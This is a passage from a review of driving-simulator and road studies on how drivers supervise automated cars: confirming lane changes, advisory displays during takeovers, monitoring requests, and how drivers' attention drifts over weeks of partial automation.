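| Average result | Automatic | Proposed and confirmed | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first braking | 1.81 s | 1.94 s | 1.66 s |
| Time to maximum deceleration | 2.96 s | 2.64 s | 2.49 s |
| Time to hands on the wheel, when steering | 1.56 s | 1.44 s | 1.41 s |
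| Variation in steering angle (standard deviation) | 14.1° | 9.7° | 10.0° |
| Minimum time to collision | 2.36 s | 2.44 s | 2.64 s |
| Gaze on the quiz between lane changes | 61.9% | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| Gaze on the road and mirrors between lane changes | 10.5% | 14.4% | 13.8% |

Drivers were slowest to start braking after confirmed lane changes, by 0.28 seconds compared with manual ones. Dillmann and colleagues had expected both confirmed and manual changes to make drivers brake sooner than automatic ones. A comparison of the automatic rides with the other two combined found no difference, because the slow starts after confirmed changes offset the quick starts after manual ones. In a separate model of how the chance of braking grew from moment to moment, drivers started about 12 per cent later after confirmed changes than after automatic ones. According to that model, 43 per cent of drivers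 in the confirmed rides had not touched the brake after two seconds, compared with 26 per cent in the automatic rides.

Drivers braked more decisively after confirmed changes than after automatic ones. Based on the differences between average times, they took about 0.7 seconds to go from first touching the brake to maximum deceleration after confirmed changes, 0.8 after manual ones and 1.15 after automatic ones. Compared with automatic changes, drivers reached maximum deceleration 13.5 per cent sooner after confirmed changes and 17 per cent sooner after manual ones.

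The slowest drivers may account for much of this gain. In the automatic rides, times to maximum deceleration had a standard deviation of 1.67 seconds, about twice that of the other rides. A few drivers who took much longer to brake fully would raise both the average and the spread. Preventing these long delays would be valuable because they are the most likely to end in a crash.

Participants who steered did so more smoothly after confirmed or manual lane changes, with about 30 per cent less variation in the steering angle, but they did not get their hands to the wheel significantly sooner. The smoother steering is consistent with the earlier lane changes having kept them in practice at handling the car.

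However, drivers did not have significantly more room after confirming manoeuvres. The minimum time to collision, a measure of how close they came to hitting something, hardly differed between automatic and confirmed rides. Dillmann and colleagues argue that reaching maximum deceleration quickly is the right response when a collision is seconds away. That is reasonable, but a driver who starts braking late may also have to brake hard to make up time, which would produce the same short interval between first touching the pedal and braking hardest.

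The gaze results support the idea that drivers stayed somewhat more involved. In the confirmed rides, the share of gaze on the road and mirrors was about four percentage points higher. The researchers measured gaze only between lane changes, so the extra looking was not part of the manoeuvres. Even in the confirmed rides, participants spent nearly four times as long looking at the quiz as at the traffic.

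The drivers were also more satisfied when they had less to do. On a scale from −2 to +2, they rated their satisfaction at 1.26 with automatic lane changes, 0.82 with confirmed ones and 0.48 with manual ones.

### What the braking times mean in metres

A simple calculation turns the times to first braking into distances. Suppose that the obstacle is stationary and 108 metres ahead, and that the car is travelling at 27 m/s. If the driver first brakes after *t* seconds and the car then slows at a constant 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the distance left when it stops is

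108 − 27*t* − 27²/(2 × 8)

The last term, the distance covered while braking, is about 46 metres in every case. With the average driver from the automatic rides, the car travels 49 metres before braking and stops about 14 metres short of the obstacle. After confirmed lane changes, it travels 52 metres before braking and stops about 10 metres short. After manual lane changes, it travels 45 metres before braking and stops about 18 metres short.

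By this formula, confirmation leaves the driver worse off than automatic lane changes do, but the formula assumes that the car brakes at full strength from the first touch of the pedal. The drivers in the experiment took time to reach full braking. An alternative assumption is that braking increases linearly from zero at the average time of first braking to 8 m/s² at the average time of maximum deceleration, and then stays constant.

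| Distance left before the obstacle | Automatic | Proposed and confirmed | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking from the first touch | 14 m | 10 m | 18 m |
| Braking that builds up | −2 m | 1 m | 7 m |

The order of automatic and confirmed lane changes has reversed. The driver who had automatic lane changes now hits the obstacle at about 18 km/h, while the driver who confirmed them stops just in time. Manual lane changes give the best result in both cases. Confirmation would have looked harmful in a study that recorded only first reactions, but the gain in the lower row is too small to prove that it helps.

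The emergencies in the simulator differed from both rows. The vehicle ahead was braking but still moving, so drivers had 4.7 seconds before a collision instead of the four they would have had with a stationary one. More than a third of the emergencies ended with a lane change instead of hard braking. Real drivers do not all brake at 8 m/s², and a wet road might not allow it. Slow drivers are also a greater concern than average ones, because someone who takes three seconds to touch the brake would hit the stationary obstacle even if the car braked fully from that moment.

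### Was it the confirmation?

In the confirmed rides, participants did more than approve a proposal. They interrupted the quiz, put their hands on the wheel, pressed the indicator, supervised the car while it overtook, returned to their lane and switched Level 3 back on. Any of these actions could have improved their later braking and steering. The experiment had no ride in which drivers approved the lane change and left the car to carry it out at Level 3, so the effect of confirmation alone is unknown.

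Steering and gaze results were almost the same for the manual rides as for the confirmed rides, although the driver's task during the lane change was quite different. Both kinds of ride made participants stop the quiz, hold the wheel and watch the traffic for a while. This is a more likely cause of the smoother steering than the act of confirming. If so, a car that lets drivers confirm with a glance in the mirror and keep their hands in their lap might produce little of the benefit.

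An earlier experiment by the same team, which Dillmann and colleagues summarise, had similar results. Drivers received four takeover requests in a 13-minute ride. They then reacted faster and steered less sharply in an emergency, but these effects were significant only when the experimenters had kept the drivers' gaze on the road. Handling the controls seems to help most when drivers also watch the traffic.

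A better test would separate the effect of approving manoeuvres from the effect of holding the wheel. One group could approve each lane change with a button and keep their hands off the wheel. Another could hold the wheel while the car changed lanes without their approval. A third could do both. All three groups could then face the same emergency without warning.

The slow start after confirmed lane changes may come from switching between automation levels rather than from the confirmations. Dillmann and colleagues suspect that participants were unsure what the car would do in the emergency. In those rides, participants had used both a Level 3 system that drove alone and a Level 2 system that steered while they supervised. The researchers had explained how to operate the car but deliberately had not explained how responsibility shifted between the driver and the system. When the alarm sounded,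 some participants may have waited to see whether the car would brake. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, the delay might not occur in a car that stayed at Level 2 throughout.

Participants also knew to expect the emergency, because they met it once in practice and then at the end of each of the three rides. The random order of the rides spread the effect of repetition across the three types, but participants who had learned that each ride ended in a near-crash may have looked up more often and prepared to act. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, repetition alone shortened takeover times by a second, several times the differences at issue here.

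Missing data add some uncertainty. The takeover analysis excludes six of the automatic rides, 19 of the confirmed ones and 16 of the manual ones. Most exclusions were due to simulator faults or a programmed vehicle that changed lane instead of braking, which should be unrelated to the driver. In four cases, however, the researchers removed drivers who already had their hands on the wheel when the alarm sounded, and who may have been the best prepared.

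The researchers acknowledge that the participants, who worked for BMW, may have rated its systems generously. The participants were also experienced drivers and may have been more careful than usual in their employer's simulator. Lane changes came about every three minutes, so drivers used the controls often. They never had to refuse a proposal, because there was no other vehicle in the target lane.

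The results apply most directly to Level 3, where drivers are allowed to play a quiz. A Level 2 driver who watches the road as required has less to gain from an interruption. A Level 2 driver who breaks the rules by looking at a phone may be in much the same position as the participants, but without a takeover request they can rely on.

### The price of handing back the wheel

If the benefit comes from holding the wheel and driving for a while, a designer might prefer to make drivers change lanes by hand. But each manual lane change in an automated car is itself a takeover, and drivers perform it less smoothly than an ordinary lane change.

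*The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing behaviour* (Madigan, Louw and Merat, 2018) compared three ways of overtaking on a simulated British motorway. The 29 participants drove at 70 mph in the middle lane until a vehicle doing 50 mph moved in about 180 metres ahead. This happened 12 times in each of three drives. In one drive, participants drove manually throughout. In another, the car steered and controlled its speed, but they had to take over to overtake. In the remaining drive, they moved the indicator lever and the car overtook for them.

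The drive with the indicator tested driver-commanded lane changes, because participants had instructions to overtake every slow vehicle and chose the moment themselves, without any proposal from the car. The experiment also had no emergency, so it can show how drivers change lanes with different degrees of involvement but not how well they respond to a hazard afterwards.

Drivers who had to take over switched on the indicator after 7.1 seconds on average, compared with 6.0 seconds in manual driving and 5.9 when the car did the overtaking. They may have used the extra second to check the traffic or to work out whether they or the car had control. They still drove less steadily than in manual driving. Their speed fluctuated more, and their strongest sideways acceleration averaged 0.88 m/s² instead of 0.73.

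The difference in sideways acceleration shrank with practice, after about six lane changes, but did not disappear. The extra variation in speed lasted through all 12. Madigan and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to settle their steering after taking over. Drivers in their own study overtook in less than 30 seconds, so they would have finished before their steering had fully recovered.

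The forces were mild and the overtaking lane was always empty, so none of this put anyone in danger. In dense traffic, however, sharper and less predictable movements give other drivers less time to react. Requiring manual lane changes may make many takeovers slightly unsteady but improve control in a rare emergency, and no experiment here measured both effects. Participants preferred to let the car carry out the manoeuvre, by 60 per cent to 37.

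### Where drivers look as a lane change approaches

*The Effect of Motor Control Requirements on Drivers' Eye-Gaze Pattern During Automated Driving* (Goncalves, Louw and colleagues, 2020) reports eye-tracking results from what appears to be the same experiment, since the number of participants, average ages and average driving experience are identical. The less drivers had to control the car themselves, the less they generally looked at the centre of the road, especially between lane changes. This difference disappeared as they approached the slow vehicle and prepared to overtake. They then looked at the road ahead in much the same way whether they were about to steer themselves or to move the indicator and let the car steer.

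This is good news for designs that leave the steering to the car, because it suggests that having to decide on a lane change is enough to bring a driver's eyes back to the road. The effect seems to fade once the manoeuvre is over, as Dillmann and colleagues found a difference of only a few percentage points in the periods between lane changes. A confirmation may therefore prepare a driver well for a hazard that appears during the lane change but only slightly for one that appears two minutes later.

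A car that only recommends manoeuvres might not have even the short-lived effect. Participants in the Leeds experiment had to notice the slow vehicle themselves to decide when to overtake, and a car that proposes the lane change removes that reason to watch. Goncalves and colleagues found no significant difference in how widely drivers' gaze spread from side to side. Drivers' gaze spread more up and down when they had to take over, because they relied more on the display in the centre of the car.

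The two papers disagree on what participants had to do while the automation was on. Madigan and colleagues report that drivers had to monitor the road and the system when the car did the overtaking. Goncalves and colleagues report that the experimenters told drivers they did not have to monitor the environment in either automated drive. Without knowing which instruction drivers received, readers cannot tell whether a driver who looked away between lane changes was neglecting the task or following instructions.

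### Drivers who saw the hazard and still crashed

Even if confirmation always kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, they might still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. The drivers supervised a car with highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag.

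Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the path and their hands on the wheel, and some participants also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the obstacle. These drivers had their hands on the wheel but expected the car to deal with the obstacle. Victor and colleagues conclude that engagement includes understanding the need to act.

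With 76 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be between about 19 and 39 per cent. The figure also combines collisions with the car and with the bag, and a driver might reasonably judge a bag not worth braking for. But the test used real vehicles on a track, and half an hour of good performance was enough to produce the mistake, while owners of reliable systems accumulate far more experience than that.

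The automation in these experiments did not ask drivers to confirm manoeuvres, so the result does not show that confirmation would fail. To work, confirmation would have to prepare drivers to recognise a stopped car that the automation will not brake for, and approving lane changes only gives them practice in judging gaps. Reminders and keeping hands on the wheel did not correct the participants' expectations on the test track. A display that advises the driver what to do during the takeover might help at the step where they failed, provided that the car has detected the hazard.

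## Advice given while the driver is taking over

When a Level 3 car meets a situation it cannot handle, it sends a takeover request, and the driver has a few seconds to choose between braking and steering. If its sensors are still working, the car could highlight the obstacle, show whether the next lane is free, or suggest an action for the driver to carry out by hand. Suggesting an action is also a recommend-only design, because the driver decides whether to follow the suggestion. However, a driver who does nothing during a takeover may hit the obstacle, which is far more serious than staying behind a lorry after ignoring an offer to overtake.

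### Four displays for the same takeover

Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues (2019), in *Rolling Out the Red (and Green) Carpet*, tested how much of this help drivers can use. Their 25 participants, aged 19 to 36, played Angry Birds on a tablet in a fixed simulator while the car drove itself at 110 km/h in the right-hand lane. A truck, tractor or moped ahead was doing 58 km/h. When the car was 12 seconds from hitting it, the seat vibrated and the participant had to take over.

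A group of cars was also approaching in the left lane at 150 km/h. In half the takeovers it was about 165 metres behind, so the driver could change lane straight away. In the other half it was about 50 metres behind and would draw level in 4.5 seconds, so the driver had to brake and let it pass.

Each participant drove for about 12 minutes with each of four displays, and took over six times with each. The displays followed the four-stage model of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, stopping short of the last stage, carrying out the action:

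- *Plain request:* the seat vibrated and nothing else appeared.
- *Sphere:* a blue sphere also highlighted the slow vehicle.
- *Carpet:* a green carpet covered the left lane if it was free. Otherwise, a red barrier ran along the line between the lanes.
- *Arrow:* a green arrow pointed left for a lane change, or a red arrow pointed backwards for braking.

The simulator drew the sphere, carpet and arrow over the driver's view of the road, a technique called augmented reality.

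As the researchers had expected, the displays did not significantly change how soon drivers looked up or first moved the steering wheel. With every display, the median driver looked through the windscreen after about 1.5 seconds and had a hand on the wheel after about two. The displays made a difference afterwards, when drivers had to choose.

| Result | Plain request | Sphere | Carpet | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
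| Changed lane in time when the lane was free | 96% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Braked although the lane was free | 12% | 33% | 3% | 7% |
| Median time to cross into the free lane | 7.0 s | 6.7 s | 5.5 s | 5.5 s |
| Waited for the group when it was close | 77% | 79% | 85% | 84% |
| Median time to first braking when it was close | 3.6 s | 3.1 s | 3.3 s | 3.0 s |
| Usefulness rating, from −2 to +2 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 1.16 |

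Drivers crossed into the free lane about 1.4 seconds sooner with the carpet or the arrow than with the plain request, and both differences were statistically significant. The car was closing on the slow vehicle at 52 km/h, so a driver who did not brake would have changed lanes about 20 metres farther from it.

The sphere, by contrast, seems to have made the choice harder. Drivers braked in a third of the takeovers where they could have changed lane. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that participants did not understand the sphere or took it for a danger signal. It may also have hidden the visual growth of the vehicle ahead, which drivers use to judge how fast they are closing on it. The sphere also drew drivers' attention to the slow vehicle, when the right choice depended on the lane beside their own.

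The evidence that the displays led to more correct choices is weaker than the evidence on timing. The paper reports no significance test for the success rates, and each percentage comes from about 75 takeovers, so the improvement from 77 to 84 per cent with the arrow amounts to about five takeovers. The situations also came in a fixed order. With three of the four displays, this order alternated between braking and changing lane, so some participants may have guessed what was coming.

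Drivers did not always follow the advice, even when it was correct. In about one in six takeovers where the group was close, they pulled out in front of it despite a red arrow in the middle of their view.

The carpet and the arrow worked about equally well. The carpet shows the state of the next lane and leaves the driver to decide what to do, while the arrow names the action. The pooled studies by Onnasch and colleagues suggested that people cope worse with a failure once automation selects actions for them. If a carpet gives most of the benefit, a designer who wants to keep the driver involved in the decision may not need the car to name an action. The arrow produced faster and stronger braking, though, so it may be better when the driver has to slow down at once.

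The researchers measured drivers' head direction because their eye-tracking data were less reliable. In the braking situation, about 70 metres after the request, drivers turned their heads away from the road ahead less with the arrow than with the plain request. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the arrow may have reduced the need to check the left lane, or may have held drivers' attention at the expense of the rest of the scene. Either way, drivers would be relying more on the arrow and less on their own check of the traffic. This did no harm in the experiment, where the advice was always correct.

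### How long it takes to build a picture of the traffic

Drivers could do without advice if they had time to assess the traffic themselves. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, measured how much time that takes. In one study, 34 people watched animated clips of a three-lane road from the driver's viewpoint. The clips lasted 1 to 20 seconds and showed four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and indicated each car's speed relative to their own.

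Participants placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to between 7 and 12 seconds, while their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Most takeover experiments give drivers only five to seven seconds, so a driver who has just looked up may know that there is a car behind in the next lane without knowing how fast it is approaching. A green carpet or red barrier can supply that judgement if the car has measured the speed correctly.

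These times are only a rough guide to real takeovers. Judging one gap before a lane change should take less time than remembering six cars. But the participants were watching the road from the first frame and did not have to put down a phone or find the pedals. In a small pilot study, seven people pressed a key when they felt they had seen enough to take over safely. They generally considered 12 seconds sufficient, and the shortest time was three seconds.

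In a second study, thirty-two people watched similar clips, some of which showed a car ahead slowing to a standstill, and then also had to choose whether to brake, steer left, steer right or leave the automation on. After nine seconds of viewing, they chose correctly in only 75 per cent of the hazardous scenes. Longer clips gave them a much more accurate picture of the surrounding cars but did not significantly improve their choices in these scenes. After one-second clips, they also had a poorer picture of the traffic when there was a hazard, because the hazard kept them from looking in the rear-view mirror.

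More time may therefore help drivers know what is around them more than it helps them decide what to do. This strengthens the case for advice, although choosing an answer after a clip differs from acting at the wheel. It is easier in some ways but harder in others because, for instance, a real driver can start braking while still assessing the traffic.

### Asking the driver to look before a takeover is certain

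The car can also issue a monitoring request, which asks the driver to watch the road because a takeover might be necessary soon. The automation keeps driving in the meantime. The car can base the request on a map of places where trouble is likely, such as pedestrian crossings, and so make it before its sensors detect a hazard. Like a request to confirm a lane change, it interrupts whatever the driver is doing, but the driver does not have to answer it.

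Lu tested monitoring requests with 41 people in a fixed simulator and analysed results from 38. The car drove itself through a town at 50 km/h while participants played games on a hand-held tablet. In each of two main sessions, the car reached five pedestrian crossings. At two of them, pedestrians stepped out from behind a bus stop or a truck, and the car sounded a takeover request and switched the automation off five seconds before it would have hit them. This was the only warning in one session, while in the other a voice also said "Please monitor" 12 seconds before every crossing, including the three where nobody was waiting.

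| Result when pedestrians crossed | Takeover request only | Monitoring request first |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road at the takeover request | 15 of 67 cases | 61 of 68 cases |
| Average time to hands on the wheel | 2.64 s after the request | 0.38 s before the request |
| Average time to first braking | 2.30 s | 1.86 s |
| Average minimum time to collision | 2.56 s | 2.83 s |

Participants took an average of 1.85 seconds to look up after a monitoring request, and nobody took longer than four. Many also put their hands on the wheel, although the request did not include this.

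The drivers had seven extra seconds, and most were already watching the road when the pedestrian appeared, yet they braked only 0.44 seconds sooner. Lu points out that braking hard for another 0.44 seconds takes a further 13 km/h off the car's speed, which could make a crash more survivable. Still, the small gain suggests that some drivers were watching the road but waiting for the takeover request before they acted.

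The monitoring requests had few drawbacks in the experiment. Participants braked unnecessarily at only one of 114 empty crossings. With the requests, they reported less workload (an average of 20.6 out of 100, compared with 26.5 without them) and higher satisfaction (88.5, compared with 80.6). Of the 38 participants, 31 preferred the system with the requests.

Between crossings, participants looked at the road about 18 per cent of the time with monitoring requests and 16 per cent without, not a significant difference. The requests drew their attention to the road when it was needed but did not make them more watchful in general. Similarly, in the Leeds study of lane changes, drivers looked back at the road as they prepared to overtake.

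Each session lasted only about 14 minutes, and pedestrians at crossings were the only hazard. An owner who passes the same empty crossing every morning might soon stop looking up. Lu cites earlier work by Tijerina and others in which people began to ignore notices of uncertainty that often required no response. A car that sends a monitoring request at every crossing on the map would produce many such notices.

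### Which aids speed the decision

Kim (2024), in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, reviews 25 simulator experiments on takeover displays and warnings, published between 2013 and 2020. Drivers reacted significantly faster with the tested aid in 17 comparisons and significantly more slowly in three, while eight showed no significant difference. These counts combine different reactions, because some researchers timed the first glance and others timed the first braking or steering, or the completed lane change. The individual results are more useful for distinguishing a quick movement from a quick decision.

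| Aid | First reaction | Driving afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sound or vibration added to a visual request | Much faster in several studies | Better lane keeping in some studies |
| More urgent wording and vibration | Faster in one study | More drift within the lane, and some requests without a response |
| Message to check for hazards | No change | More mirror checks |
| Light or seat vibration showing which way to steer | Faster steering | More lane changes in the right direction with vibration |
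| Path, arrow or marked hazard drawn over the road | No significant change | Often smoother or quicker manoeuvres |

Sounds and vibrations mainly prompt the driver to start taking over. In an experiment by Naujoks and others, drivers reading a magazine took 6.19 seconds to put their hands on the wheel after a visual request alone and 2.29 seconds when the request came with a sound. According to Kim, differences between types of warning fade in the later stages of a takeover. A loud tone can make a driver look up from a magazine, but it does not indicate whether the next lane is free.

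By contrast, visual advice drawn over the road did not significantly speed up the first intervention in four experiments, including the one by Eriksson and colleagues, but it affected how people drove afterwards. In a study by Langlois and Soualmi, drivers with such a display adjusted their speed more gently to slower traffic in the lane they were joining. They also usually changed lane with more distance to spare, except where a short motorway exit limited their room.

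Directional signals may help with both stages. Drivers started to steer sooner when a light or a seat vibration indicated which way to go. In another experiment, by Telpaz and others, the seat vibrated on the side from which a vehicle was approaching, and drivers changed lane faster and checked their mirrors more often. Like the carpet, this signal gave information about the traffic, and the driver chose what to do.

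More information can also slow the driver down. In two of the experiments Kim reviews, drivers took longer to intervene when the car added a visual message to a sound. In one, the average time rose from 3.24 to 4.61 seconds. A driver with 12 seconds available may be able to use the extra time to understand the situation, but if only three seconds are available, the same message could delay the only useful action.

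### When the advice is wrong or missing

A driver can follow an arrow faster than they can check whether its advice is right. In the experiment by Eriksson and colleagues, the median driver looked up after about 1.4 seconds and, when shown the arrow, crossed into the free lane after 5.5 seconds. That leaves roughly four seconds to check the mirror, decide and steer across.

Suppose the car had shown the green arrow when the faster group was only 50 metres behind. The first car in that group would have drawn level after 4.5 seconds. A driver who followed the arrow at the usual pace would have crossed the line a second later, into a car that was alongside or just passing. A quick look in the left mirror would prevent this, but drivers may skip it if they trust the arrow. The opposite error, a red arrow when the lane is free, would cause unnecessary braking. This could lead to a collision from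 behind, but the driver would have more time before reaching the slow vehicle.

Eriksson and colleagues recommend future research on wrong advice, which they did not test. They name two errors a driver might make: doing something unsafe because the display suggests it, and failing to act because no suggestion appears. Both are forms of automation bias.

In an earlier experiment by Lorenz and others, which Kim reviews, all the drivers shown a green path around an obstacle followed it on very similar tracks. When a red area marked the danger instead, a quarter braked without changing lane. The uniform response to the green path is desirable if the path is safe, but nearly every driver might make the same mistake if the software has overlooked a motorcycle.

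The figures from the arrow experiment give a rough idea of how reliable such advice has to be. When the faster group was close, drivers made the correct choice in 77 per cent of takeovers with a plain request and 84 per cent with a correct arrow. Let *a* be the share of arrows that are correct and *w* the share of drivers who choose correctly despite a wrong one. The arrow then improves the average only if

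0.84*a* + *w*(1 − *a*) > 0.77

If every driver follows a wrong arrow, *w* is zero and the arrow has to be right more than about 92 per cent of the time. If half of them notice the error, about 80 per cent is enough. These thresholds depend on a difference of only five takeovers, and the experiment provides no value for *w*. The calculation also treats all wrong choices as equally serious.

Advice may be least reliable in some of the takeovers where drivers need it most. A modern car usually detects nearby vehicles correctly, but a takeover request often means that something unusual has happened, such as a blocked sensor or a road layout that the software cannot interpret, and the same problem could make the advice wrong. In the simulated takeovers, the car correctly identified both the slow vehicle and the gap in the next lane. A real car that detected both could probably have braked or changed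 lane by itself.

Lu tested what happens when guidance does not appear. After the two main sessions, participants drove a third in which the car sent a monitoring request before a crossing and pedestrians stepped out, but the car did not send a takeover request. The researchers had told participants beforehand that the car would request a takeover only if it detected the event.

Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians, although their eyes were on the road and their hands were on the wheel. In interviews afterwards, all three said they had been expecting and relying on the takeover request. The others braked later and came closer to the pedestrians than they had the second time they received both requests, taking 2.37 seconds on average to brake, compared with 1.82. The extra practice they had by then should have made them faster.

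With so few participants, the true share of drivers who would crash could be anywhere from about 2 to 21 per cent. Some participants may also have found it easier to wait because the pedestrians were not real. Even so, the failure resembles the test-track crashes that Victor and colleagues observed, where drivers watched an obstacle and expected the car to deal with it. After only a few perfectly reliable takeover requests, some participants in Lu's experiment learned to respond to the request instead of the pedestrian. Lu proposes testing whether drivers rely less on the takeover request if the proportion of monitoring requests that are followed by a takeover request varies.

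Another approach is to show drivers how well the automation is working before they have to take over. In an experiment by Helldin and others that Kim reviews, a display rated the system's capability on seven levels. Drivers took over faster and trusted the car less when snow or fog reduced visibility, as they should. They could consult that display while the car was still driving itself, but a confidence rating attached to the arrow would be one more thing to read in the four seconds between looking up and changing lane.

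## How ordinary drivers' attention and understanding change with use

In most experiments on confirmation and takeovers, participants drove for an hour or two after someone explained the car to them. Owners use the same system on the same roads for months, often without any instruction. They may learn where the system fails, or only that looking away usually has no consequences.

The longer studies followed drivers who supervised automated steering and speed control, commanded lane changes or let the car start them. They track drivers' attention, which a careful check depends on, but do not measure how carefully experienced users check before confirming a manoeuvre.

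### How drivers differ from airline pilots

Much of the theory behind driver confirmation comes from aviation, where professionals supervise the automation. An airline pilot has to qualify on a type of aircraft before flying passengers in it, whereas a driver can use lane centring as soon as they get the car. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviews 59 studies of Level 2 systems. Two of the studies found that owners knew no more about these systems than people who had never owned one. Researchers in one of these two studies suggested that long manuals put owners off and that dealers give them too little guidance.

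Pilots regularly rehearse failures in a simulator, while most drivers meet their first failure in traffic. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) staged a failure for 96 drivers who were supervising a Level 2 car on a test track, at times while texting or watching a video. Halfway through, either the car drifted out of its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly came into view ahead. Afterwards, drivers were more likely to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. One staged failure can therefore make drivers more careful, but each person took part for only about four hours, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

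An airliner has a second pilot who can notice a wrong input or a missed warning, but a driver usually has nobody in that role. The closest substitute in a Level 2 car is the driver monitoring system. In the San Antonio crash, that system counted a 0.2-second glance as attention to the road.

Pilots also often have more time than drivers to recover, except near the ground. The Boeing 747 that Kaber and Endsley describe fell thousands of feet before its crew regained control, while a driver approaching a stopped car at motorway speed has only seconds.

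In Olson and Sarter's consent experiment, even trained pilots often approved instructions they should have refused, so better training alone is unlikely to make drivers good at refusing bad proposals.

### What drivers know about the car

A driver who confirms a lane change needs to know what the car has checked and what it has left to the driver. Reviewers at the National Centre for Social Research found gaps in much more basic knowledge. In one survey, only 9 per cent of more than 700 people knew that Tesla's Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. In an American road study that compared partial with full automation, 10 per cent of participants understood both modes and who was responsible in each.

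Even people in the car industry can misunderstand these systems. In a French simulator study of Renault employees, 38 per cent of those who had to keep their hands on the wheel did not know that the system switched itself off in situations it couldn't handle. Some older drivers in an Austrian study thought that lane assistance could overtake other vehicles.

Drivers may overestimate how well they understand the system. In two studies in the Department for Transport review, drivers rated their own understanding highly but did badly on tests, particularly when asked to identify the system's limits. In a third study, in China, self-ratings broadly matched test results.

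Drivers' mental models, meaning their understanding of how the system works, become more accurate with use. Their understanding of simple interactions plateaus at a high level, but participants in some studies still had an inaccurate model of other interactions after several sessions.

Evidence is mixed on whether experience corrects excessive trust. In a study by Walker and others, participants who drove a Level 2 car on real roads afterwards trusted it less to cope with rain, darkness or a deer, although they had not encountered all of these. But in a survey about Autopilot, people who had used it for longer trusted it more, perhaps more than its abilities justified. Both results could be right, because a first drive may show drivers how clumsy the system can be, while months without an incident teach them little about its limits.

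What drivers are told about a system beforehand also affects how they use it. Russell and colleagues trained some participants to expect a highly capable steering system and others to expect a limited one, regardless of which they were about to drive. On public roads, those who expected a capable system were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, whichever system they were driving. The training did not measurably affect how quickly drivers responded to the staged failure. In every group, several drivers let the adaptive cruise control respond to the slow vehicle instead of braking themselves.

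DeGuzman and Donmez, cited by the reviewers, consider it impractical for drivers to memorise every limitation of a system. They recommend teaching drivers that the system makes mistakes, which the driver has to correct. For a recommend-only car, this would mean telling drivers that each proposal may be wrong. A carmaker that advertises its proposals as the result of a thorough safety check could encourage drivers to assume they are right.

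### Attention over weeks of use

In a four-week trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), volunteers drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) reported in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* that, later in the trial, drivers were more likely to take their eyes off the road or their hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. Reagan said this likelihood more than doubled over the month. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, he suggested that some drivers "may be getting lulled into a false sense of security".

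The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020) reported that drivers in the same trial were 12 times more likely to take both hands off the wheel than they had been 30 days earlier. But Reagan's statement, which the article quotes, compares drivers who had got used to the lane centring with drivers in manual control. The factor of 12 therefore combines the effect of having the automation with any change over the month.

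Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, reported less worrying results. They gave each of 30 people with no experience of Level 2 automation one of five cars to commute in for six to eight weeks, and filmed them. The cars were two Tesla models, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan. Once a week, participants had to drive without the automation.

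On the weekly control days, the same people drove the same commute by hand, which addresses a common weakness of road studies. Drivers tend to use automation where driving is easy, and people also text more there. A simple comparison of automated and manual driving can therefore make automation seem responsible for behaviour that easier driving encouraged.

Participants used the automation for more than 70 per cent of their time on the interstate and preferred manual control when driving was demanding. They did not show significantly more fatigue or fidgeting than on the control days. Their texting and radio use also did not fit the usual assumption that automation leads to dangerous distraction.

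However, the cars issued warnings more often as the weeks went on. They usually do this when the driver has looked away or put too little force on the wheel. Drivers may have become less attentive, or they may have learned that they could safely wait for a warning before responding. The cars also warn drivers to take over in poor conditions, so the increase does not come only from inattention. If drivers do learn to wait for warnings, a request for confirmation could become another prompt they wait for.

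Differences between the two trials may explain the conflict. Only nine of the 30 commuters drove a Volvo, and systems vary in how quickly they warn a driver who lets go of the wheel. A driver can also show no fatigue while looking at a phone.

Dunn and others proposed that drivers' attention changes over time because they begin with a cautious learning phase and then become more willing to do other things. In their naturalistic data, which the Department for Transport review summarises, drivers with experience of Level 2 were nearly twice as likely to do another task with the automation on as when driving manually. Drivers new to it tended to do less. But Cooper and colleagues point out that the evidence for these phases came from two separate studies, and that no single study had shown the same drivers passing from one phase to the next. People who choose to buy such a car may also be more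 inclined to use their phones.

The reviewers report that McDonnell and colleagues (2024) measured drivers' workload and engagement before and after six weeks of practice with Level 2 automation. With practice, workload fell on simple roads, such as a straight highway, but stayed high on a curved mountain highway. Studies that found drivers as engaged as in manual driving mostly used beginners, and the reviewers suggest the novelty of the system may have kept them interested.

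This suggests that confirmations in a recommend-only car would be most useful on quiet, familiar roads, where drivers' attention is most likely to drift. But the car would have fewer slow vehicles to overtake there, so it would request confirmation less often. It would request confirmation more often in dense traffic, though some drivers would already have switched the automation off.

### Lane changes on real roads with Super Cruise

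GM's Super Cruise can change lanes at the driver's command or by itself, so researchers can compare the two in the same car. Llaneras and colleagues lent cars with the system to 12 drivers for ten days each and recorded them on public roads around Washington, D.C. They first showed the drivers how to use and override the system, and let them try some commanded lane changes.

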